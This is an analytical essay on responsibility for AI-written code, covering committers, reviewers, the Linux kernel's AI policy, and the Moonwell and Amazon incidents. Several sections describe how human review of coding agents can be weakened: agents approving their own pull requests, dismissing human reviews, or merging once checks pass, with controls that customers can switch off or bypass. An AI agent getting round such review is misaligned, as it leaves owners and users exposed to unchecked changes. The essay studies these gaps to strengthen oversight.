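But the term can also become an excuse. It applies only to people who had little control, so anyone who uses it has to show that first. Flight 447 hit the sea about four minutes after its sensors froze, and its pilots couldn't take longer. Ben also approved the change in four minutes, but he faced no emergency. He deserves some of the blame if he was free to spend an hour on it. But if he had 30 more approvals due that afternoon, the company may be using him as a crumple zone.

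An article on AIhub criticizes Elish's idea for a different reason, arguing that it covers blame after a failure but misses the work people do to prevent failures. Reviewers who regularly catch an agent's mistakes make the agent look reliable, but they get little credit for this work and are blamed when they miss a mistake.

### The responsibility vacuum

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that overloaded reviewers are a predictable result of using agents on a large scale. They distinguish authority, the formal right to make a decision, from capacity, the ability to work out in the time available what a change does and how it could fail. For a decision D and any party E, they define a vacuum like this:

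Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

In words, the decision took effect, and nobody had both the authority to make it and the capacity to judge it.

The argument compares the rate at which changes need approval (G) with the rate at which a person can properly check them (H). Suppose Ben needs an hour to check each change and reviews for eight hours a day, so H is eight changes a day. If six changes arrive each day, he can understand all of them, but if 40 arrive, he has only 12 minutes for each. Romanchuk and Bondar hold that somewhere above H, real checking gives way to "ritual review", in which people rubber-stamp changes based on signs such as a row of passed tests. They think that adding automated tests makes this worse, because each one gives a busy reviewer another reason not to open the code.

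Farrag and Saber point out that the paper contains no empirical data. Romanchuk and Bondar say it needs none, because any fixed review capacity will be exceeded if the rate of changes is high enough. That is true, but it shows only that a vacuum can occur. The review backlogs that Chen and Stratton found suggest that some teams let changes wait instead of approving them without proper review. A reviewer with too many changes can also read the riskiest ones properly and skim the rest. The claim about automated tests is doubtful too, because a good scanner rule could have blocked Ana's change before Ben saw it.

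The strongest reason to doubt the vacuum is that somebody decides how many changes the agents may submit and how many reviewers there are. Ben may be unable to judge a particular change, but a manager who can see 40 changes a day arriving for one reviewer has the authority and knowledge to act. Romanchuk and Bondar's own remedies depend on such a person. They suggest limiting the agents to what people can check, making someone responsible for a whole batch or system, or letting automated systems release code and treating the results as the organisation's liability.

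### Sharing responsibility without dividing it

For compensation, it makes sense to divide responsibility among the many candidates in shares, with perhaps 40% for Ben and 30% for Ana. If the customers lost €100,000, every euro the tool provider pays them is one the company doesn't have to pay.

Two people can each be fully to blame for the same failure. Suppose two lifeguards are watching a pool, both leave to make phone calls, and a swimmer drowns. Either could have saved the swimmer by staying. The other's absence doesn't halve either lifeguard's blame, and a third absent lifeguard wouldn't reduce it to a third. Similarly, if Ana and Ben each had the time and knowledge to catch the flaw in the code, each is fully answerable for missing it, even if the other was careless too.

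Other people's duties can still change what we can reasonably expect of someone. If the company tells Ana that a specialist checks all code that opens files, she can reasonably spend less time checking that code. But if she merely assumes that Ben will check it, and he assumes that she has, neither has much of an excuse.

People who share a duty may each leave it to the others. That is a good reason to assign specific tasks to specific people, but more than one person can still be at fault when something goes wrong.

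### Blame afterwards and duties beforehand

Blame depends on the knowledge and control people had at the time, and assigning duties beforehand can give them more of both. If the company makes Ben responsible for reviewing file handling, trains him and sets aside an hour for each such change, he will be much more likely to catch the flaw, and it will be fairer to blame him if he doesn't try. Bovens treats accountability as happening after the fact, but adds that people who expect to be questioned later adjust what they do now.

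After a failure, many software companies hold a blameless review to find out how it happened without looking for anyone to punish. Engineers at Etsy and Google helped popularise the practice in the 2010s. The main argument for it is that the company needs the truth. Ana may be the only person who knows that she never read the code that opens the file. If she could lose her job for admitting this, she may keep quiet, and the company won't learn that its deadlines leave no time to read code.

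Blame can also end an investigation too early. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher quoted in *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, said that a "root cause" is "simply the place where you stop looking any further". Once everyone knows about the theft, the missing check looks obvious, and it is easy to blame Ben and stop looking. But if the company dismisses him and changes nothing else, the next reviewer will have the same queue and the same one-approval rule.

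Critics fear that blameless reviews are too lenient and let managers blame "the system" for their own bad decisions. A company can reduce that risk by examining managers' decisions as closely as Ben's and keeping a separate disciplinary process for serious misconduct, such as hiding evidence or ignoring a clear warning from the agent. A blameless review can still meet Bovens's definition of accountability, because consequences don't have to be punishments. For example, the company could require the platform team to add a second approval for risky code, or stop the team from setting merge rules alone. These internal measures don't change what the company owes its customers.

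### Five criteria for assigning responsibility

Five criteria are useful for judging rules about who should answer for AI-drafted code: knowledge, control, cost of prevention, traceability and the ability to repair the harm. These can point to different parties, so a rule may do well on one criterion and badly on another.

Knowledge covers what a party knew about the danger and what it could reasonably have found out. Ana knows what the feature is for, while the tool provider is better placed to know which mistakes its agent tends to make.

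Control means having a real chance to prevent the harm, with enough time and authority to use it. A reviewer who can reject a change only by missing every deadline has less control than the merge rules suggest.

The cost of prevention matters because if the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply has to pay for the harm, it has a reason to prevent it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea from law and economics, the "cheapest cost avoider", in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Suppose agents at Ana's company make 1,000 changes a year, and a reviewer needs six minutes to check each one for path traversal, or 100 hours a year in total. If the platform team can spend 20 hours building a safe way to open files and blocking all others, it is the cheapest cost avoider for this flaw. But if the danger is that one customer can open another's invoices, the cheapest cost avoider may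 be Ana, who can state in her request who is allowed to see what. The cheapest cost avoider therefore varies with the type of flaw, and it may be someone who doesn't deserve any blame.

Traceability is whether an investigator can later identify a party and establish what they did. The documentation Farrag and Saber collected contained no record of whether users had carried out the checks that the providers' terms require. A rule that depends on how carefully Ben read the code would therefore be hard to apply.

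Repairing the harm takes money, but someone also has to correct the code, warn the customers and change any stolen passwords. Ana could probably fix the download feature in an hour, but she couldn't compensate thousands of customers. The company may be able to do that. Only the tool provider can change the agent to stop it making the same mistake in other companies' code.

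## The case for holding the committer responsible

Ana's name is on the pull request, so a simple rule would make her answer for all 400 lines, including the 380 that the agent wrote. The argument for such a rule has four premises:

1. The committer chose to use the AI tool.
2. The committer can inspect the result before anyone else.
3. The committer vouches for the code by submitting it under their own name.
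4. The committer is easy to identify.

So the committer should answer for the code as if they had written it.

The argument also assumes that someone who could have checked a piece of work, or held it back, is responsible for its faults once they hand it over. People generally accept this in other jobs. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented, and the chatbot's role did not excuse them.

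Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that the committer has to answer, not that nobody else does.

### The Linux kernel's rule

The Linux kernel project has the best-known version of this rule. The kernel is the core of the operating system that runs most web servers and every Android phone. Contributors email patches (proposed changes) to maintainers, who each look after part of the code and decide what goes into it. Linux 7.0, released in April 2026, included the project's first written policy on AI coding tools.

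*AI Coding Assistants*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, requires the person who submits AI-written code to review all of it, make sure it complies with the kernel's licence, sign it (AI agents may not), and take full responsibility for it.

The signature is a line at the end of the commit message that begins "Signed-off-by" and gives the person's name and email address. With this line, the contributor certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement the project adopted in 2004, after the software company SCO had claimed that Linux contained its code. The contributor certifies that at least one of these is true:

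- They created the patch, in whole or in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's licence.
- They based it on earlier work whose licence allows this.
- Someone who certified the same thing gave it to them, and they haven't changed it.

Contributors who sign off on a patch also accept that the project will keep a public record of it. Maintainers who pass the patch on add their own sign-offs, so an accepted patch usually carries several names.

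The certificate covers where the code came from, not whether it works or is safe, so a contributor could honestly sign a patch with a path traversal flaw in it. The code's origin is also what the user of an AI tool knows least about, because they can't see whether the model has reproduced somebody else's code. In *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development*, an article for the Linux news site LWN, Corbet (2025) doubts that submitters can judge the copyright status of AI output any better than maintainers can.

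The certificate may not even fit such code. A commenter on an earlier LWN article argued that none of the certificate's clauses can apply to AI output, which would make the sign-off invalid. That seems too strong for a patch that a person has partly rewritten, since the certificate covers work they created "in part", but it is a reasonable worry about a patch that an agent wrote entirely.

The kernel project bars agents from signing because, it says, only humans can legally certify the DCO. There is also a practical reason for the rule. A certificate is useful because the project can hold the signer to it, for instance by refusing their later patches. If an agent signs, the project has nobody to hold responsible.

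A companion document, the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, requires contributors to understand and be able to defend everything they submit. If they can't, maintainers may reject the patches without a detailed review. The guidelines apply when a tool created a meaningful part of the contribution, such as a new function from a chatbot, but not when it only corrected spelling or renamed variables. Contributors should explain which tools they used, for which parts and with what prompts, and how they tested the result.

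A newer part of the Linux kernel documentation gives instructions to AI tools. An assistant that looks for bugs must write a fix, state what it couldn't build or test, and leave the result for a person to review. It "must never send anything itself". If agents follow that instruction, a person always decides whether to submit the patch.

### How the kernel community reached it

The debate began with a patch credited to Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, in Linux 6.15. At a conference in June 2025, Levin said that an AI model had written the whole patch, including its description. *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025) reports that Levin had reviewed and tested it. The patch made only a small change to how a lookup table was organised, but Levin's use of AI surprised some developers, including the maintainer who had accepted the patch.

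Two proposals followed that summer. David Alan Gilbert wanted a "Generated-by" line for code from any tool, including older tools that follow fixed rules. Levin suggested listing the AI tool as a co-developer and supplied configuration files to teach coding assistants the kernel's procedures. Vlastimil Babka called Levin's files premature, because developers might assume the configuration took care of everything and they needn't worry about the result. Lorenzo Stoakes also wanted an official policy for people to come first.

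Few of the developers Corbet quotes thought a ban would work. Kees Cook called one "not useful, realistic, nor enforceable", and Mark Brown expected people to use the tools quietly whatever the project decided. They kept returning to the person who sends the patch. Levin said, "AI doesn't send patches on its own - humans do". Steve Rostedt suggested stating that a sign-off also means the submitter understands the code and can fix problems with it. Al Viro wanted somebody behind every patch who could handle "active questioning" about it.

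David Hildenbrand thought this could fail because he expected contributors who couldn't explain their own patches to paste his questions into the tool that had written them. Corbet also doubted that a document would stop people from submitting patches they didn't understand, which maintainers had been receiving for years.

According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), kernel maintainers agreed at their annual summit in late 2025 that human accountability was non-negotiable, that purely machine-generated submissions should be rejected, and that contributors should disclose their tools. Levin promised to write these points down but did not commit to enforcing them. In *[PATCH v2] docs*, he then proposed the text that became the policy.

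### The tag that few people used

The 2026 policy also asked for an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and the model version. The line disclosed the tool's use but didn't count as a signature or reduce the submitter's responsibility. Cook had thought such a line would help if the project ever needed to find every patch from a particular tool, and Rostedt had thought it could reveal patterns in a tool's bugs.

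The tag lasted about six months. In July 2026 Christian Brauner complained that it gave AI companies free advertising and proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model). The shorter tag would have defeated Cook's and Rostedt's purposes, because nobody can trace one tool's mistakes through a label that covers every tool. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* passed the proposal on and mentioned that at least one maintainer was already stripping the tags from patches.

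Other developers wanted to drop the requirement. In a message that Stoakes (2026) quotes, Babka pointed out that nobody could enforce it, since a contributor could deny having used AI. Ted Ts'o, another long-standing developer, answered that governments still ask everyone to file tax returns although some people lie. The next person to reply in that mailing-list thread, which was about removing the tag, said this example showed the weakness of rules without consequences. Tax offices audit and fine people, while the kernel had no way to check who had used AI.

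Levin, who had written the policy, then proposed removing the tag. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 commits Levin counted towards Linux 7.3 carried it, although developers believed that AI use was much more common. Some contributors had never heard of the requirement, and others deliberately ignored it. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reports that maintainers agreed to remove the tag at their summit in Prague on 8 October. By early November it was gone from the online documentation. The policy kept the four duties and the request to explain tool use when submitting a patch.

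LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post, argues that this will protect AI tools from blame, because when serious defects turn up, nobody will easily be able to tell whether AI wrote them. The loss is real but small, because so many patches went untagged that a missing tag was never good evidence that a person had written the code.

Without the tag, the kernel's rule comes closer than before to placing responsibility purely on the committer. The permanent record has to show who signed, and that person has the same obligations to the project whether or not they used AI. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, defended this by asking sarcastically whether developers should also have to give up compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions. The comparison supports holding the committer responsible, since nobody excuses a bug because a compiler produced the faulty instructions.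 But it doesn't explain why the kernel asks people to read what AI tools produce. Because a compiler's output closely follows the source code, programmers rarely read it, whereas Ana's agent had to fill in what she hadn't specified.

### Projects that chose differently

QEMU, a program that lets one computer imitate another, uses the same certificate as the kernel, the DCO, but unlike the kernel, its 2025 policy turned away AI-generated contributions. The copyright status of AI output was unsettled, so a contributor couldn't credibly certify that they had the right to submit it. QEMU took the DCO's wording more seriously than the kernel, which in effect left that legal risk to each signer's judgement.

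Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024. According to It's FOSS, Gentoo's council was worried about copyright, quality and ethics. The NetBSD operating system treats AI-written code as "tainted" and requires written approval from its core developers before anyone adds it. This rule moves part of the decision from the committer to the core developers.

All these policies depend on committers being honest. A ban may deter careful people who would have disclosed their AI use, without stopping those who would have hidden it. But if a maintainer discovers AI use, a ban is easier to apply than the other policies, because the project can reject the patch without arguing about whether the contributor understood it.

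There is little evidence on whether any of this changes behaviour. Rahman and colleagues cite one study that associated adopting AI policies with more disclosure and longer review discussions. But projects may adopt a policy because they are receiving more AI code, which alone could increase both. The kernel's 10% suggests that a written request achieves little if nobody checks. Neither result shows whether accepted code has fewer flaws.

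Informal sanctions can be severe, even for a developer with no manager to answer to. The lead developer of GZDoom, a program for playing the 1990s game Doom on modern computers, added AI-written code without saying so. When other contributors objected, he told them they were free to start their own version. Most of them left to do so, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux lays down the law on AI generated code*.

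### When the employer chooses the tool

Kernel contributors usually decide for themselves how to write a patch, but many employees don't. In August 2025 Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had fired engineers who, without a good excuse, missed his deadline to start using AI coding tools. Soon afterwards he said he wanted AI to write more than half of the company's code by October. Engineers there had little choice about using the tools.

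This weakens the first premise less than it seems to. The decision to submit the code matters most, and an engineer who has to use an agent can still read its work, correct it or throw it away. Armstrong also said that people should review and understand the code. Engineers can meet a target for AI's share of the code and still read it carefully, though the target makes it slightly harder to reject a bad draft.

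If Ana needs an hour to read 400 lines properly and her manager expects 4,500 lines a day, she would have to read for more than 11 hours a day. She can't meet that target and also do her duty as a committer, so if responsibility depends only on her signature, she will take the blame for her manager's decision.

Without such a target, the size of an agent's output is a poor excuse. Ana decides how many pull requests she opens, while Ben can't control how many his colleagues send him. If she can read only three of the agent's ten drafts today, the other seven can wait. The kernel's guidelines against submitting what one can't defend follow the same reasoning.

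### What a signature proves

A sign-off shows that a particular person made a claim, so others can ask that person about it and hold them responsible if it was false. Unlike a test result, it gives no evidence about the code itself, since it takes a second to add and looks the same whether or not the person has read the code.

Reviewers seem to care who owns a change. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 29.3% named unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written pull request, compared with 14.6% for a human-written one. Respondents also gave less weight to the author's track record when the code came from AI, and more to the expertise of the person who had prompted the tool. A signature identifies who owns the change, but it helps reviewers judge that person's expertise only if they already know the signer.

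Committers can also vouch for more or less when they sign a patch. When Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, submitted fixes for problems that an AI-assisted search had found, he told reviewers to verify everything independently before trusting it. If every committer added such a warning to every patch, nobody would be vouching for the code, and the third premise would no longer hold.

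Understanding the code doesn't guarantee that it is safe, either. In October 2026 Torvalds, who knows the kernel better than almost anyone, posted ten patches for a slowdown that occurs when many processors read the same file. Slashdot quotes reports that Claude Code wrote the implementation, the tests and the first documentation, and reviewed the code under his direction, while he ran the speed tests himself. Other developers then found that he had missed a race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations happen in an unlucky order.

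He might have missed it in his own code too, since race conditions are hard to see. He hadn't failed in any duty by posting the code, because it was in a development branch for others to examine. The case shows that a committer can inspect the code first, which is the second premise, and still leave serious faults for someone else to find.

### Agents with their own accounts

When an AI agent commits code under its own name, the rule seems to apply to nobody. The Linux kernel project avoids this problem by requiring a human sign-off. Companies can similarly treat whoever assigned the task as the committer, and GitHub's cloud agent already lists that person as a co-author of its commits.

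Holding the committer responsible works if that person has seen the code. Suppose Ana assigns an issue to the agent on Friday, and the agent opens a pull request on Saturday that Ben approves on Sunday. Ana has never seen the code. She can answer for how she described the task, but she never vouched for the solution. A company that wants a committer who vouches for the code would have to hold the pull request until Ana has read it and put her name to it.

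Sometimes nobody assigned the task. A company can set up an agent to fix every new scanner alert overnight, and the last human decision may have been to switch the feature on. Naming an engineer as the committer of those changes would record someone who had no part in the work. The fourth premise is weaker than it looks even for ordinary commits, because Git doesn't verify names by default and squashed commits can mislead people about who did what.

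### People who can't read the code

The second premise fails completely for people who build applications with AI and can't read the code. Projects like the kernel can turn them away, but they can publish their own websites without anyone's approval.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, showed the danger in early 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said he hadn't written any of its code. Within days of launch, the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change the site's database. The database held private messages, about 35,000 email addresses, and about 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords for the agents' accounts. The site's public code contained a key to the database. That is normal for this kind of database if access rules limit what the key can access, but Moltbook hadn't set up those rules. Like Ana's download feature, the site worked without the protection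 it needed.

Schlicht has run technology companies for years, so he may have been able to read the code and just not looked. But a complete beginner could easily have published the same site with the same flaw, and couldn't have found it by reading the code.

That beginner's mistake was to publish the site without a competent check, though it would be unfair to blame them for failing to recognise a missing access rule. They knew that they couldn't judge the code and that strangers would trust the site with their data. They could have paid someone to check it, used a service that sets safe access rules by default, or avoided collecting private information. Similarly, a landlord who knows nothing about electricity is at fault if he wires a flat himself instead of hiring an electrician and then lets it to tenants.

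This reply depends on the beginner having some idea of the danger. They may have none if an AI tool builds their site in an afternoon and describes it as ready to launch. A teenager who publishes a homework planner deserves little blame for not knowing that databases have access rules. The committer rule would still identify the right person to contact about a flaw, but that person might not understand the report.

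### Which failures the rule prevents

Whether responsibility makes people more careful depends on how likely they are to face a consequence. Suppose one in 100 of Ana's unread changes has a serious flaw, and half of those flaws ever come to light. Even if she could catch every flaw by reading each change for an hour, she would spend 200 hours, or five working weeks, to avoid one incident. She might do that to keep her job, but probably not to avoid an awkward meeting. These numbers are invented, but in general reading takes time every day, while the penalty for not reading is rare and may come years later.

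Viro's "active questioning" adds a more immediate risk. If a maintainer is likely to ask why a patch works as it does, a contributor who hasn't read it could be embarrassed the same week, even if the patch has no flaw. The contributor can still ask the AI tool for an answer, as Hildenbrand worries, but a few follow-up questions will often expose that. These questions probably deter carelessness much more than the signature does.

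The rule should therefore work best against carelessness by people who expect to keep contributing, because they have a reputation to protect and can read the code. It may also stop some of them from submitting code they suspect was copied, because they have to certify that they have the right to submit it.

Holding senders responsible for their patches works much less well against strangers who send one poor patch and never return. They lose little when a maintainer rejects it, but the maintainer has already spent time on it. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that a reviewer of the kernel's memory management code stepped down because of the time lost to low-quality AI patches. Making each sender responsible doesn't limit how many patches arrive.

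The rule can establish who must answer for other failures, but it does little to prevent them. An expert may miss a flaw after careful reading, a beginner may be unable to recognise one, or a manager's target may leave no time to read the code. More pressure on the committer won't help much in these cases, because the committer either tried already or had no realistic way to do better.

If Ana missed the flaw because she didn't read the code, though she had an hour to do so, holding her responsible gives her a good reason to read it next time. But if she read every line and didn't think of file names that begin with two dots, she needed someone else to ask what happens when a customer sends one.

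## The case for holding the approver responsible

Ben was well placed to ask that question. He had written neither the request nor the code, so he was less likely to share Ana's assumptions about what customers would send. He was also the last person who could stop the change, and the repository shows that he let it through. The argument for holding approvers responsible rests on these three features of their job: independence, the final chance to stop a change, and a recorded decision. Someone who accepts that job and then lets a bad change through should answer for it.

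There is some evidence that reviewers help prevent defects. In research cited by Farrag and Saber, McIntosh and colleagues studied three open-source projects and found more defects after release in parts of the code where participation in code review had been low. Neglected code may have both fewer reviewers and more defects, so the research doesn't prove that better review would have prevented the defects.

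Ana vouched for the code, and Ben vouched that he had checked it. If he read all 400 lines carefully and still missed the flaw, he did what he had agreed to do and deserves little blame, though he should explain what he checked. If he skimmed them, he failed at his own job.

The code can also change after the last approval. GitHub can merge a pull request automatically once it has the required approvals and passes its checks. According to Farrag and Saber, GitHub cancels the automatic merge if someone without write access adds commits, but not if the commits come from a person or agent with write access. Ben could then be on record as approving code written after his approval. Administrators can prevent this with two optional settings. One cancels earlier approvals when new commits arrive, and the other requires an approval from someone other than the last person to add commits. If they left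 both off, it would be unfair to hold Ben responsible for the late additions.

### One check or two

Many organisations don't let anyone take a dangerous step alone. Banks, for example, often require two employees to authorise a large payment. In software, this two-person principle usually means that someone other than the author has to approve a change. The second person may catch an honest mistake, and also makes sabotage harder, because a dishonest employee would need an accomplice or a careless colleague.

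A second check catches fewer mistakes than multiplying the two people's miss rates would predict. Suppose Ana misses 20 of every 100 flaws, and Ben catches 80% of the flaws in an average change. If their mistakes were unrelated, Ben would catch 16 of the 20 flaws Ana missed, and four would reach customers. But those 20 are probably harder to spot than average, so he might catch only ten.

If Ana prompts an agent and then approves its work herself, only one person has checked the code, even if the agent is listed as its author. She is a second check on the agent's mistakes but not on gaps in her own request. Her approval also doesn't protect against sabotage, because she could ask the agent to build a hidden way into the company's systems and then approve the result. The agent might refuse, but the company would then be relying on the agent's training instead of a colleague's judgement.

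### Whose approval counts

According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a user's own approval of a Copilot pull request doesn't count toward the number of approvals the repository requires, so another reviewer has to approve it. An earlier version of the page specified that this applies to the person who asked Copilot for the pull request. Microsoft's training page *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* describes a stricter rule, under which that person can't approve the pull request at all and needs someone else to do it.

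GitHub also stops people from approving pull requests they opened. Ana would therefore need Ben's approval even if she had pasted the agent's code into her own pull request, so she gains nothing by opening it under her own name.

In Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, a committer is a developer whom the project trusts to approve changes. Two committers have to review every change, and an author who is a committer counts as one of the two human reviewers, whether or not they used AI tools. Authors must review and understand all their code before they send it for review, and should point out AI-assisted parts they aren't confident about. Anyone who sends code they don't understand may lose their committer status.

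Both rules can lead to the same pair of people, even though Chromium counts Ana as a reviewer and GitHub doesn't. If Ana is a Chromium committer, she and Ben are enough reviewers. On GitHub, if the repository requires one approval, Ana can request the change and Ben can approve it.

Chromium requires Ana to read and understand the code, whereas GitHub lets her assign a task to Copilot and never look at the result. In that case, GitHub's rule guarantees at most one human approval, so a company that wants two people to read the code has to require two approvals. If the repository requires no approvals, Ana can merge the change alone.

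Under Chromium's rule, Ben can reasonably expect that Ana has read the code and could explain it, so he can spend his time on what she might have overlooked. On GitHub, he may be the first person to read the code, so if he treats it like a colleague's finished work, he is assuming that someone has checked it, when perhaps nobody has.

### When software gives the approval

Farrag and Saber ask whether each control blocks a change until someone has checked it, and whether the checker has to be a person. The table shows what they found in the documentation of four tools in August 2026.

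| Tool | Control before a merge | Does a person have to act? |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | The agent can't approve or merge its own pull request | Yes |
| Claude Code | In auto mode, a block on merging a pull request that no human has approved, until a person retries the merge | In auto mode only |
| Cursor | An agent can approve changes up to a risk level the customer has chosen | Not for those changes |
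| Devin | Advice that a person should review the change | No |

Default settings and user options weaken some of these controls. Claude Code's block is off by default on Enterprise plans and in unattended runs. In GitHub's Copilot app, a user can tell Copilot to fix whatever is holding up a pull request and merge it as soon as GitHub's rules permit. Farrag and Saber counted 15 controls, at all stages, that block work until a person or a tool has checked it. For 13 of them, customers can turn the control on or off or may be able to bypass it.

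Cursor's agent rates the risk itself, and it withholds approval if an AI reviewer has reported a problem that needs a human. According to the documentation, this doesn't replace a full code review. A customer can also let an agent dismiss a person's review. If the agent rated Ana's download feature as low-risk, it could approve the change before Ben had opened it.

GitHub later announced a similar option in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (1 September 2026). Administrators can let Copilot's approval count toward the number of approvals a pull request requires. The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. A team could let Copilot approve changes to its documentation but not to code that opens customers' files.

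Five days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. The September announcement leaves open whether Copilot can also approve those pull requests. If it can, Copilot's approval of its own code could satisfy a repository's requirement for one approval, and a human would only have to press the merge button.

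When an AI agent approves a change, there is no human approver to hold responsible. Somebody decided to trust the agent to approve changes, but calling that person the approver would wrongly suggest that they had judged Ana's code.

### What the record leaves out

Even when a person approves a change, the record shows only that they clicked a button. GitHub normally holds back its automated jobs on Copilot's changes until someone with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows", because the jobs may have access to passwords and other secrets. The jobs then run whether or not that person has read the changes. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn this step off, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026).

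The terms of service of several AI coding tools make the customer responsible for checking the output, but Farrag and Saber found no record that would show whether anyone had done so. GitHub's audit log, which lists who did what in an organisation, records that someone submitted a review, but not what they examined or whether they approved the change or only commented. GitHub keeps these entries for 180 days, so, as Farrag and Saber point out, nobody could use them after seven months to find out who had endorsed a change. The pull request's own page usually still shows who approved it, but neither record shows whether Ben looked at the code that opens the file.

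Such a record might exist somewhere that Farrag and Saber didn't look. Later readers refuted five of their eight original claims about features missing from the documentation. Still, it isn't surprising that they found no record, because reading leaves no trace, and a compulsory box marked "I have read this code" would only record another click by the approver.

Ben could have left better evidence by adding a test that requests a file outside the downloads folder and checks that the server refuses. The test would have shown that he had thought about the danger, and it would have exposed the flaw. Even a short comment about what he had and hadn't checked would have given an investigator more information than his approval does.

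### Moonwell's missing multiplication

In February 2026 a faulty change got past an AI reviewer, human reviewers and a public vote at Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending service. Users deposit tokens as collateral and borrow against them. If the collateral becomes worth too little, anyone can repay part of the loan and take some of the collateral in return. Moonwell therefore needs an accurate price for every token, which it gets from a component called an oracle.

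One of the tokens, cbETH, was worth about 1.12 ether, another cryptocurrency. To get its price in dollars, the oracle should have multiplied 1.12 by the dollar price of ether. According to Moonwell's report, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, the new setup left out this step and gave the price as $1.12 instead of about $2,200.

Automated traders immediately began repaying about a dollar of debt for each token they took. They seized 1,096 tokens, worth about $2.4 million. Many borrowers lost most or all of their cbETH, and Moonwell was left with about $1.78 million of bad debt, meaning loans no longer backed by enough collateral. Its risk manager restricted new borrowing within four minutes, but traders kept seizing existing collateral. Correcting the price required a vote and a waiting period, which together took five days.

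Rekt's anonymous article *Moonwell* gives the fullest account of the approvals. GitHub's Copilot reviewed all four changed files and left four comments. Human reviewers then approved the change, and 99.1% of the vote was in favour.

It seems wrong to hold the voters most responsible just because they were the last people who could stop the change. Most of them presumably relied on the developers to have checked the code. The last person with formal power to stop a change may be much less able to judge it than someone earlier in the process. Here, the human reviewers were probably the last people in the process who could be expected to understand the price calculation.

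The reviewers and voters hadn't written the change, but their independence didn't help, because nobody compared the new price with the market price. A fifth or sixth approval might have failed in the same way. Mikko Ohtamaa of the company Trading Strategy pointed out that a simple automated test for implausible prices would have caught the error, and Moonwell had no such test.

The reviewers had good reason to ask what price the new setup would produce. Moonwell had already lost almost $3.7 million in November 2025 because of a wrong price for a different token, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*. Anyone who checked the new setup's price would have seen a token worth thousands of dollars priced at about one dollar. How much blame the reviewers deserve still depends on how much time they had and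 what the contributor had told them, which neither Rekt nor Protos reports.

Much of the public argument was about AI because the commit listed Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author. Rekt concludes that the AI made the error, but it attributes only other edits to Claude, such as a test for negative prices. The Snowflake dispute showed that a co-author line proves little about particular lines of code. The security auditor who first blamed Claude later said that even a senior developer could have made the same mistake, but he still faulted Moonwell for not testing thoroughly enough.

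If good developers make this kind of mistake, the contributor deserves less blame for it. The same point is a weaker excuse for the approver, since teams have reviewers to catch the mistakes good developers make. But a senior reviewer could overlook the missing step too, so the auditor was right to ask for better tests, which perform the same check every time without relying on a reviewer to remember it.

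### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

If ordinary reviewers miss too much, a company can require more experienced ones. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that Amazon was doing this after a series of outages on its shopping site. Fortune (2026) described one outage in which customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts.

The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* cites an email, obtained by a newspaper, in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president at Amazon, told staff that the site's availability "has not been good recently". A briefing linked a "trend of incidents" to changes made with the help of AI. Junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for such changes.

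Amazon denied introducing any new approval requirements. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune later reported that someone had removed the reference to AI from the briefing before the meeting, and that the Financial Times had seen both versions. The deleted reference shows that somebody at Amazon had suspected AI, perhaps mistakenly. The public evidence doesn't settle whether the rule ever existed.

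Real or not, the rule has something to recommend it. Senior engineers are more likely to recognise a dangerous change, and junior colleagues can't easily pressure them into approving it. But a company can't quickly create more of them. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* argues that the rule would add to the workload of a much smaller workforce, since Amazon had reportedly laid off more than 30,000 people since October 2025. (That figure doesn't show how many of them could have reviewed code.)

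The rule would also apply only to changes made with AI, so a junior engineer in a hurry could avoid the extra approval by not mentioning the tool. The Linux kernel's experience suggests that many people wouldn't disclose their use of AI. If Amazon's account is right, a rule limited to AI-written code wouldn't have covered the incident with the wiki, even though a senior engineer might well have known that the page was out of date. It would make more sense to require senior approval for any change that could stop customers from checking out, whether or not AI helped write it.

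### What Ben can say in his defence

Ben might object that the flaw looks obvious only in hindsight, since nobody had told him which of the 400 lines to worry about. Ohtamaa's experiment after the Moonwell loss shows how much being told where to look can help. He gave the pull request to Claude and asked which oracle address was incorrect and why it made the ether rate wrong, a hint Moonwell's reviewers did not have.

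The company can correct for some of this by giving the same pull request to several engineers who haven't heard about the theft, with the same description and amount of time Ben had. It should mix in some harmless changes so they don't expect a flaw. If four out of five ask what happens when the file name points outside the folder, Ben missed something most of his colleagues would have caught. If none of them asks, ordinary review wasn't enough for this kind of flaw, and it would be unfair to single him out.

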